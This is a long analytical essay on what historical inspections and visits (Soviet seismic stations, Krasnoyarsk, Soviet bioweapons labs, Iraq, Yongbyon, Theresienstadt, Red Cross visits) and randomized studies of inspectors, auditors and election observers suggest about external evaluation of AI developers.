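In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans. Reagan administration officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, knew about this charge. That October, Velikhov suggested inviting a credible third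 party to check.

The third party was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that had never done seismology. One of its physicists, Thomas Cochran, had independently drawn up a similar plan. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how Velikhov spent a weekend in May 1986 getting government approval and then signed an agreement with the group. By July, American seismologists were setting up instruments in Kazakhstan.

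The Americans couldn't enter the test site. But according to a Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина and Пилипенко, 2018), their hosts gave them maps and geological data and let them choose where to put three stations 200 to 300 kilometres away. When Soviet seismologists came that November to choose matching sites around the American test range, the State Department wouldn't let them into Nevada, so they had to pick the sites without seeing them.

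The Soviet Union kept the power to shut the stations down. In February 1987, after the United States had declined to join the moratorium and had carried out another test, the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing and told the Americans to turn off their equipment for at least three days. Cochran had asked Gorbachev in person to let the stations keep running, but the request was refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The Soviet Union gave the same order before every test it carried out that spring. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*, an NRDC lawyer said the group now took a shutdown as a sign that a test was a few days away. The stations could therefore help show that the Soviet Union wasn't testing but couldn't measure its tests.

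They still produced useful science. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock under Semipalatinsk than under Nevada, so an equal explosion there produces waves more than twice as large at the same distance. American officials had made too little allowance for this when they accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on tests that the two countries agreed to in 1974. In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at both sites, and specialists from both countries concluded that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had never broken the limit. The project also showed that three stations could detect an explosion as small as about ten tons of TNT.

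Seismologists who took part told Амрамина and Пилипенко that specialists on both sides had already known most of the results. Soviet readers had less chance to learn of them, because censors cut articles about the supposed violations out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union.

The quickest political effect was in Washington. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he put a display about the seismic stations along the route House members took to vote. In August 1986 the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate didn't pass a halt for another six years. The Soviet government resumed testing in the meantime, but in June 1990 it signed a protocol that allowed each country to inspect test sites and use seismic stations on the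 other's territory.

### A radar in the wrong place

An American spy satellite discovered a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a defence of its whole territory. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet land. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

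In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff and two scientists, one of them Cochran, visit the radar site. They had four hours there, with access that the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) called "wide but not unlimited". They saw several floors of one building and two floors of the other, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete.

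The delegation got the engineering right. The building had no protection against a nearby nuclear explosion, and the spacing of the receiver's components made it unsuitable for guiding interceptors. The radar was for early warning, a less alarming purpose than the Reagan administration had claimed. But the delegation announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", partly because it was unfinished. This was a poor answer to the legal question, which depended on where the radar stood and which way it faced, both of which the satellite had shown four years earlier.

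Soviet officials knew this too. On 24 December 1986, nine months before the visit, the Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed the government's many explanations about space tracking. George Washington University has since released the note.

Two months after the visit, six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, set out their options for a coming summit in *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues, 1987). They preferred a trade in which both sides dropped their complaints about each other's radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The Soviet government made much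 the same offer publicly in July 1988, while still denying any violation.

The Soviet government dropped its denial in October 1989, when Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he implied that the military had misled civilian leaders and said it had taken them some time to learn the whole truth. That may be so, but Katayev had written down the essential fact almost three years earlier.

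The defence ministry chose the prohibited inland site mainly to save money, because building at a permitted site in the far north would have been extremely difficult, according to two former Soviet arms control experts whose book Michael Krepon discusses in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). The visitors had therefore dispelled a false suspicion, but they had also cleared their hosts of a violation when the hosts' own files showed otherwise.

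### Did the visitors change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. He also found that these supporters became less effective after 1989, although the Soviet Union had become more open and they could promote their ideas more freely. Persuading the leader may be enough to change policy in a centralised state, but many other people can block the change in a more open one.

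The main rival explanation is economic. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet Union was under much heavier material pressure than earlier scholars had assumed, and that the new ideas in Moscow largely reflected this pressure. They accept that ideas can matter. But it matters less which scientist recommends a policy when a country's economic problems clearly point to that policy.

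The order of events makes it hard to argue that the seismic stations themselves changed Soviet policy. Gorbachev stopped testing eleven months before the first American instruments arrived, and Velikhov was offering access before the NRDC was involved. This timing is still consistent with Evangelista's claim, which is about influence built up over years. Soviet and American scientists began a series of exchange visits after Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, and Velikhov could have passed some of their ideas to Gorbachev well before the instruments reached Kazakhstan.

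The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, so American government pressure can't explain why the Soviet Union stopped for 19 months. Economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want a calmer and cheaper rivalry, but it doesn't explain why he let in an American environmental group. Evangelista's explanation fits well here, at least for the form that the Soviet policy took.

The effect of outside access is harder to establish for the radar, because American pressure was intense. In February 1987, the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call on the Soviet Union to dismantle it, according to the Reagan Library (1987), and repeated the call on 16 September, days after the congressmen had come home with their favourable verdict. The United States would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons, which Gorbachev badly wanted, until the radar was gone. In July 1988, Powell told Reagan that his advisers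 were split over whether to declare a "material breach" (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*), which could have given the United States grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar later that month.

The visit may have contributed to one change, a halt in the radar's construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that, in that July announcement, a Soviet official said construction had stopped the previous October, a month after the Americans came. The same paper's *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, which can't be right if an official was already describing it in July. The visit and the halt could also both have come from an earlier decision to calm the dispute.

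The scientists probably influenced how the Soviet Union showed its good faith, and perhaps how soon, more than whether it wanted agreements. Von Hippel and colleagues, who were there, make the fairly modest claim that they and many others helped.

The Soviet Union also tended to open sites where the truth was better than Washington alleged. In 1989 Velikhov took Americans to a laser site at Sary Shagan that a Pentagon publication had described as part of a secret missile defence programme. They found only low-powered lasers, whose operators said they had failed to detect a reflection even from a satellite fitted with a special reflector. Visits like this corrected exaggerations but revealed nothing about sites where the truth was worse.

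### The biological weapons laboratories

While Velikhov was showing Americans radars and lasers, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had joined in the 1970s. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The British and American governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Both governments pressed Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites.

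The hosts had removed or disguised incriminating equipment, and they used up time with long speeches and meals. The visitors still saw laboratories and production equipment far larger than vaccine research needed, and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox, which only two laboratories, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta, had international permission to keep. Senior staff quickly denied it. The inspectors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they couldn't prove it to anyone who preferred the official explanation. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat manager who had helped to organise the deception, confirmed much of it after he moved to the United States in 1992.

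That year Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's civilian biological sites and then work out rules for visiting military ones. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian inspectors asked to see American pharmaceutical plants, including some of Pfizer's, and the companies worried about losing trade secrets to visitors who openly suspected them of making weapons. Russia wouldn't open its military laboratories, and the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting them. By the mid-1990s the process had collapsed, and Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors ever since.

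Reciprocity gave Russia a reason to take part, and it worked for a while. But it also limited inspections to what the most reluctant participant would allow, and it brought in private companies that had no part in the original dispute. The American firms' complaint closely resembles AI developers' complaint about evaluators who also work for their rivals.

### Iraq's declared sites

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About twice a year, inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and counted the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. They repeatedly and correctly found that none was missing. Iraqi scientists in other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

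In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, inspectors again found the declared material in place. Iraq hadn't yet removed the material, but had already started a crash programme to turn it into a weapon.

Iraq lost the war that followed, and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 they found trucks moving uranium-enrichment equipment away from a military base, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep them back. In September they found documents about the weapons programme in a Baghdad office building and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards surrounded them in the car park for four days. Within months, inspectors had found an effort that years of accurate inspections had missed. They had help from a defector and from satellite pictures that governments now shared.

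The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including relevant research, uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. They can also ask to check other places when a declaration doesn't fit the rest of the evidence. A state may protect commercial secrets, for instance by covering equipment, but must still give inspectors a reasonable way to answer their question.

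More than 140 states now apply the IAEA's Additional Protocol. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Inspectors had not yet found the experiment. But joining the protocol is voluntary, and North Korea has never joined.

### What North Korea chose to show

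Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first visited North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon in January 2004 with an unofficial American group. The government had expelled international inspectors a year earlier and said that it had since turned its used reactor fuel into plutonium for weapons. Hecker saw that the fuel was no longer in its storage pond. When he asked for more evidence, his hosts brought out a glass jar containing about 200 grams of metal. The metal was heavy and slightly warm, as plutonium would be. He told a Senate committee that month that North Korea could probably make plutonium metal, but that he had seen nothing to prove it could build a bomb. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

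North Korea had long denied having a programme to enrich uranium. In November 2010, officials there unexpectedly showed Hecker two halls full of modern centrifuges, about 2,000 by their count. They hurried him past the viewing windows, and he couldn't confirm that the machines were running or what they were producing. He thought North Korea could hardly have built such a plant in the time it claimed without practising somewhere else. That meant there was probably another site, but the visit gave him no way to find it.

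North Korea showed Hecker real things because it wanted Washington to believe in them. His access provided useful information that was true but selective, like a seller's advertisement. It helped that he was an expert who said exactly where his evidence stopped. Construction continued, and by 2013 the government had roughly doubled the size of the centrifuge building. Nothing suggests that his visits slowed the programme, and the government hadn't invited him for that purpose.

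### Theresienstadt as staged access

The SS used the ghetto of Theresienstadt, in occupied Czechoslovakia, to hold Jews before deporting most of them to death camps. The Danish government wanted to know what had happened to several hundred Jews the Germans had sent there from Denmark, and the Germans agreed to a visit. On 23 June 1944, they admitted two Danish officials and Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

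This was staged access, in which the host arranges what visitors see to mislead them. For months beforehand, the SS had prisoners paint houses, plant gardens and build a playground. In May it deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that the ghetto would look less crowded. The visitors followed a planned route along which prisoners acted out rehearsed scenes. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, played a mayor with a car and driver, and told the visitors what the SS had ordered him to say.

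Rossel didn't speak to any prisoner alone. He wrote a favourable report that said the Germans didn't send people on from Theresienstadt. That autumn, they deported more than 18,000 of its prisoners to Auschwitz. The SS had been keeping some earlier arrivals from Theresienstadt in a separate "family camp" at Auschwitz, and many historians think it did so in case the Red Cross asked to see them. In July 1944, a few weeks after Rossel's visit, the SS killed most of the prisoners who remained in the family camp.

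Most of the Danish prisoners survived, and Denmark's repeated questions and food parcels probably helped to protect them. Outside attention therefore did some good, but mainly for the people whom outsiders asked about by name.

A bad inspection can be worse than none. Without Rossel's visit, people would have had rumours and the testimony of escaped prisoners. The visit added a neutral witness who contradicted them. When the film-maker Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979, Rossel said he would sign the same report again, because he had described what he saw.

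In four of the six cases, the most important fact reached outsiders by some other route than the visit.

| Case | What the host controlled | What visitors established | What outsiders learned another way | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Entry to the test site; when the instruments ran | Small explosions were detectable; Kazakh rock made tests look larger | Specialists had known most of it | Resumed testing, then accepted inspections in 1990 |
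| Krasnoyarsk, 1987 | Time and rooms | The radar was for early warning | Its illegal position, from a satellite | Stopped building; admitted the breach in 1989 |
| Soviet biological sites, 1991 | Preparation, route and explanations | Facilities too large for their stated purpose | The scale of the programme, from defectors | Admitted the programme; kept military sites closed |
| Iraq before 1991 | Which sites it declared | Declared material was all present | The secret programme, after a war | Hid equipment until inspectors found it |
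| Yongbyon, 2004 and 2010 | Everything | Probable plutonium; a modern centrifuge plant | — | Tested weapons and enlarged the plant |
| Theresienstadt, 1944 | Everything, including what prisoners said | Nothing reliable | The killings, from escaped prisoners and survivors | Deported more than 18,000 people |

### Silence in exchange for repeated visits

The Red Cross committee still visits prisoners in many countries, on stricter terms than Rossel had. Its delegates ask to see every prisoner and every part of the prison, to talk to prisoners of their choice without a guard present, and to come back as often as they want. They write down the prisoners' names, which makes it harder for a government to make someone disappear. In return, the committee reports what it finds only to the authorities.

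Governments that would never admit a journalist let delegates visit prisoners if the delegates keep their findings confidential. A delegate who returns after three months can see whether the beatings have stopped and whether the prisoner who complained is still there. But the public, and often the prisoners' families, don't learn what the delegates know.

Abu Ghraib shows how serious that drawback can be. During 2003, the committee repeatedly told American officers in Iraq that soldiers were abusing prisoners. In October its delegates saw men held naked in dark cells and broke off their visit to demand an explanation. The committee's warnings may have helped some prisoners, but the worst treatment continued for months. The scandal became public only when photographs reached the press in April 2004, forcing the American president to apologise. Somebody leaked the committee's confidential report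 soon after the photographs appeared.

The committee's policy allows it to condemn a government publicly only if the violations are serious and repeated, its delegates have seen them or have reliable evidence, private appeals have failed, and speaking out would be in the victims' interest. It publicly condemned Myanmar's government in June 2007, after the government had stopped private interviews with prisoners and its army had forced prisoners to carry supplies through combat zones. The committee also reserves the right to publish a whole report if a government quotes only the flattering parts. In October 1942 its members decided against a public appeal about the treatment of civilians, although they knew about the deportation of Jews. The committee has since called its wartime record on this a failure.

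An evaluator who reports only to a company's managers also trades silence for access, but often on worse terms than the Red Cross. The Red Cross keeps its findings confidential, but it publicly names the countries where it visits prisoners and can announce that it has suspended its visits. The silent exit in METR's pilot could hide even the fact that an evaluator had looked. An AI evaluator could copy the Red Cross rules by stating in advance what would make it speak publicly, so that a company would know the consequences of ignoring a private warning.

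### Private interviews with Iraqi scientists

When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they knew how much they depended on people who would talk. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave them the right to interview anyone without Iraqi officials present and to take scientists and their families abroad. Few scientists wanted this, and many insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. Hans Blix, the chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Nobody went abroad. Blix had never liked that idea, because a scientist who left with some relatives would leave others behind.

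American officials took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council in February that Saddam Hussein had threatened scientists with death if they revealed anything. The threat may well have been real. But after the invasion, American investigators searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme, so the scientists who had denied having such weapons had mostly been telling the truth.

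Frightened people behave in much the same way whether or not there is something to hide. A scientist who asked for a tape recorder might have wanted to prove to his government that he had revealed nothing and to stop the inspectors from misquoting him. A private interview didn't help much when his government knew it had taken place. The inspectors would have learned more from the interviews if Iraq had been unable to punish anyone, but no resolution could ensure that.

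### What carries over to companies

AI developers can control a visit in most of the ways these governments did. They can decide which models an evaluator examines, approve the staff who answer questions, and prepare before anyone arrives. Inspectors in Iraq reported accurately on the buildings they saw, but the relevant work was in other buildings. An evaluator confined to agreed models and periods could also report accurately and miss what matters. The cases also suggest that evaluators need a source of information that the host doesn't control, such as the satellite that observed Krasnoyarsk or Pasechnik, the defector who described the Soviet biological programme.

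An AI company's staff are much freer than his colleagues in Baghdad were. They can resign, hire a lawyer and work for a competitor the next month. Those who talk usually face dismissal or a lawsuit at worst. This makes private interviews far more promising than they were in Baghdad, although people with valuable shares and a confidentiality agreement will still be careful.

Companies also have no sovereignty. A court can order OpenAI to hand over its messages, and a government can search its offices or stop it from selling a product. The Soviet Union could keep its military laboratories closed for decades because nobody could make it open them without risking a war. Competitors are another check that closed states lacked. They can test a rival's public products and hire people who know how the rival works, but they have no duty to tell the public what they find.

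In other respects, a company is harder to inspect than a state. Satellite images can't show what a training run is for. Iraq needed trucks to move its enrichment equipment, and inspectors saw them, but an engineer can delete a model or change its permissions in minutes. The United States spent billions of dollars watching the Soviet Union and had its own nuclear scientists to interpret what it saw, but most of the people who best understand frontier AI models work for the companies that build them.

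The examples are also subject to two selection effects. Gorbachev's Soviet Union let Americans in because its leaders had already decided to behave differently, so we can't credit the visitors with everything that came next. The hosts also chose the sites. Suppose a state has ten sites, three of which hide violations, and lets outsiders visit four. If the state chooses the four, it can show only clean ones, so four favourable reports would mean little. If the visitors choose at random, they have an 83% chance of reaching at least one of the three, so four favourable reports would be much stronger evidence of compliance.

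Of these cases, Iraq best separates the effect of access from the effect of a government's willingness to cooperate, because its government was no more honest in 1991 than in 1990. Inspectors saw what Iraq had declared in 1990, and they found the programme after Iraq had to let them see the rest in 1991. But the lost war that gave them this access also brought them a defector, foreign intelligence and the threat of more bombing, so the comparison can't show how much they would have found with the new rights alone.

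## What do measured studies of inspectors, auditors and observers show?

Researchers can estimate the effect of inspections on factories, banks and polling stations by comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones, because there are hundreds of similar sites and inspectors reach only some of them. No such comparison is possible for the visit to Krasnoyarsk. In several of these studies, inspectors were assigned to sites by lottery, so the inspected sites can't have looked better just because well-run sites were more willing to let inspectors in.

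### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from businesses in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency picked with 409 similar, eligible ones that it didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or wages, although critics often say that inspections lead to job losses.

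According to the US Department of Labor's review, the study compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups, so lasting differences between firms shouldn't affect the result. The main weakness is that the data include only reported injuries, so an employer who discouraged staff from claiming compensation would wrongly appear safer.

The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and assigned some inspections at random. The researchers estimated that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%.

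Inspectors in both programmes could issue citations and fines. The studies therefore measure the effect of a visit by someone who can punish, and are weaker evidence of the effect of a visitor who can only write a report.

### Closer supervision of banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, so the evidence on banks is especially relevant to Anthropic's plan. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and a bank that is among the largest in one district might rank much lower in another. Records of supervisors' time show that they spend more of it on the largest banks in each district than those banks' size, complexity and riskiness would explain.

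Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared these top-ranked banks with similar banks that got less attention. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They didn't grow more slowly or make less profit. Their shares were less risky but had correspondingly lower returns, so shareholders may have given up some return for the extra safety.

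A follow-up paper, *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020), reports that the benefits of supervision emerge during downturns. Researchers who looked only at good years could have wrongly concluded that supervision did nothing, and the same could happen in a study of AI developers during a year without serious incidents.

The study's main weakness is that banks were not randomly assigned more supervisory attention. The biggest bank in a region might attract safer borrowers for reasons unrelated to supervision. The very largest American banks, which have teams of resident examiners, are also hard to match with similar banks. The researchers worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks itself. But other studies have found similar results. In 1983, the agency that supervised savings banks moved a district office from Little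 Rock to Dallas and lost many of its staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, whose work a New York Fed overview cites, found that savings banks in that district were then examined less and took more risks.

### What resident examiners didn't say

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed had examiners working inside some of the world's largest banks. Beim (2014) told a Senate committee that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked him in 2009 to find out what had gone wrong. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, had unrestricted access to the New York Fed and wrote a confidential 27-page report that later became public.

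Staff told Beim that supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), managers made decisions by consensus and sent findings through several layers of vetting, which weakened the findings. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. According to another passage, quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process."

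CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that examiners also told Beim how much they needed their managers' support when a bank complained about them, and how demoralising it was not to get it. The article's headline claims much more than this evidence supports. Beim collected staff opinions after the crisis and had no comparison group, so his report can't show how much harm the deference did.

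Beim's report is consistent with the study by Hirtle and colleagues, because closer supervision can make banks safer even if the supervisors are too polite to achieve everything they could. But the report is a warning for embedded evaluators, because bank examiners became deferential even though they worked for a public body and the banks couldn't send them away. AI evaluators have even more reason to be polite, because a developer can send them away.

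### Election observers in Armenia

In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, international observers followed lists of polling stations that their organisers had drawn up without regard to where they expected fraud. Because this assignment was close to random, Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, treated it as a natural experiment and compared results at the observed stations with results elsewhere. The incumbent, Robert Kocharian, did about six percentage points worse at the observed stations in the first round and about two points worse in the second.

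This suggests that observers stopped some people from stuffing ballot boxes for him. But a candidate's vote share is only an indirect measure of fraud, and the lists weren't truly random. The comparison also can't show whether the fraud stopped or moved elsewhere.

Suppose a party plans to add 100 false votes at each of two polling stations. When an observer arrives at one, the party moves 40 of that station's false votes to the other and gives up on the remaining 60. The observed station then has no false votes and the unobserved one has 140. Comparing the two gives a difference of 140, but the observer prevented only 60 false votes. If the party had instead become nervous and cheated less at both stations, the same comparison would have understated the observer's effect.

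### Did irregularities move in Ghana?

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln, 2012) reports an experiment designed to measure displacement directly. Before Ghana's 2008 election, the Electoral Commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some people had lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but the parties also drove supporters to registration centres, and each accused the other of bringing people who weren't entitled to register there.

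The researchers randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to go without. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas, the smaller units into which constituencies are divided. Observers from a Ghanaian coalition of civil society groups visited those areas unannounced, for an hour or two at first and for up to a day on later visits. The number of observed areas near each unobserved one also varied randomly, so the researchers could see what happened in unobserved areas close to observed ones.

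The number of registered voters had grown by an average of about 26% since 2004 across all 868 electoral areas. In constituencies with observers, growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in the areas assigned an observer than in the others. But each observed area within five kilometres of an unobserved one raised growth there by about 2.7 points. This is what would happen if party agents learned where the observers were and drove their supporters elsewhere to register.

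Apart from these local effects, registration also grew 4.1 points less across the constituencies with observers, perhaps because people heard about them. This result is less certain than the other two (p = 0.086, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve). Overall, the researchers estimated that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, so displacement cancelled only some of the benefit.

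When the researchers left neighbouring areas out of their analysis, they detected no effect of observers. Some of the extra registrations had moved to unobserved areas, and areas with an observer often had another nearby.

The study's main weakness is that nobody could tell which registrations were false. Observers might, for example, have lowered the numbers by making officials stricter with genuine voters. The researchers checked this by asking officials whether anyone had demanded identification. About 60% said yes where they knew of an observer's visit, compared with 56% where they knew of none, so added strictness probably wasn't the explanation. However, many of those officials hadn't worked on the registration themselves.

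*Electoral fraud or violence*, a later study of Ghana's 2012 election, also found displacement, but how much depended on local politics. It found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. In areas that one party dominated, party activists moved fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas, they moved violence instead, which takes less local organisation.

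EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* concludes that observers reduced fraud overall. Even in districts with many observers, overvoting (more votes than registered voters) rose by only 13% at unobserved stations. But the shift of fraud to unobserved stations was very large in party strongholds, while in competitive districts observers deterred fraud even at stations they didn't visit. *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud* reports that unobserved stations near observed ones were 75% more likely to experience fraud than stations in areas with no observers.

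An AI company resembles a party stronghold in that a single management controls every site and can easily move work between them. However, Ghana's party agents shared a strong reason to cheat, while many of a developer's staff would object if managers asked them to hide an unsafe experiment.

Comparisons between countries are less encouraging than these experiments. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* cites cross-national research that associated election monitoring with either no improvement or worse elections. Monitors may go to the elections people are most worried about, which would make monitoring look useless or harmful even if it helped. A study of AI developers would have the same problem if companies tended to invite evaluators just after a serious incident.

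### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. Before 2009 each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and received the report, which also went to the state's pollution regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors seem to have made up some of the readings.

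Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
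- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks more closely earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

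Under the new system, this share fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement can't have come just from recruiting more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the difference larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

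Even so, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, partly because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

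The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers thought 473 plants were too few to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee can go on inventing readings if nobody rechecks them. Even with rechecks, auditors have a reason to be lenient if they still depend on plants to hire them. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee won't cover the cost of taking measurements.

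Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus itself made auditors more honest, but its start date wasn't chosen at random, so something else might have changed at the same time.

AI evaluators who refuse payment still need the developer to invite them back, and nobody routinely sends a second team to check a random sample of their findings. A pooled fund would deal with payment but not with these two problems, which Gujarat's old system also had. Rechecks might be the easiest addition, since a second evaluator could repeat a few tests without full access to the company.

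Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but described these figures as far from definitive.

### Visits to prisons and police stations

No government has let researchers draw lots to decide which prisons get visitors, so the evidence on torture is weaker. The largest study is by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, who examined 16 countries between 1985 and 2014. They scored each country on how common, widespread and severe torture was, and on four kinds of protection:

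- safeguards during detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer and telling the family about the arrest;
- prosecution of torturers;
- monitoring by independent visitors;
- bodies that receive complaints.

Detention safeguards had the strongest association with less torture. Monitoring and prosecution also helped, but less, according to a study co-author's summary on International Law Observer. Complaints bodies did not detectably prevent torture, though they may still give victims some remedy.

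The benefit of detention safeguards depended on what police did, not on what the law required. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Does torture prevention work?* says that safeguards work when police apply them from the first moments of custody. A rule that every prisoner must see a lawyer can protect someone on the first night, whereas a monitor may come only twice a year. This suggests that evaluators of AI developers might do more good by persuading a company to monitor every internal run than by examining a few runs themselves.

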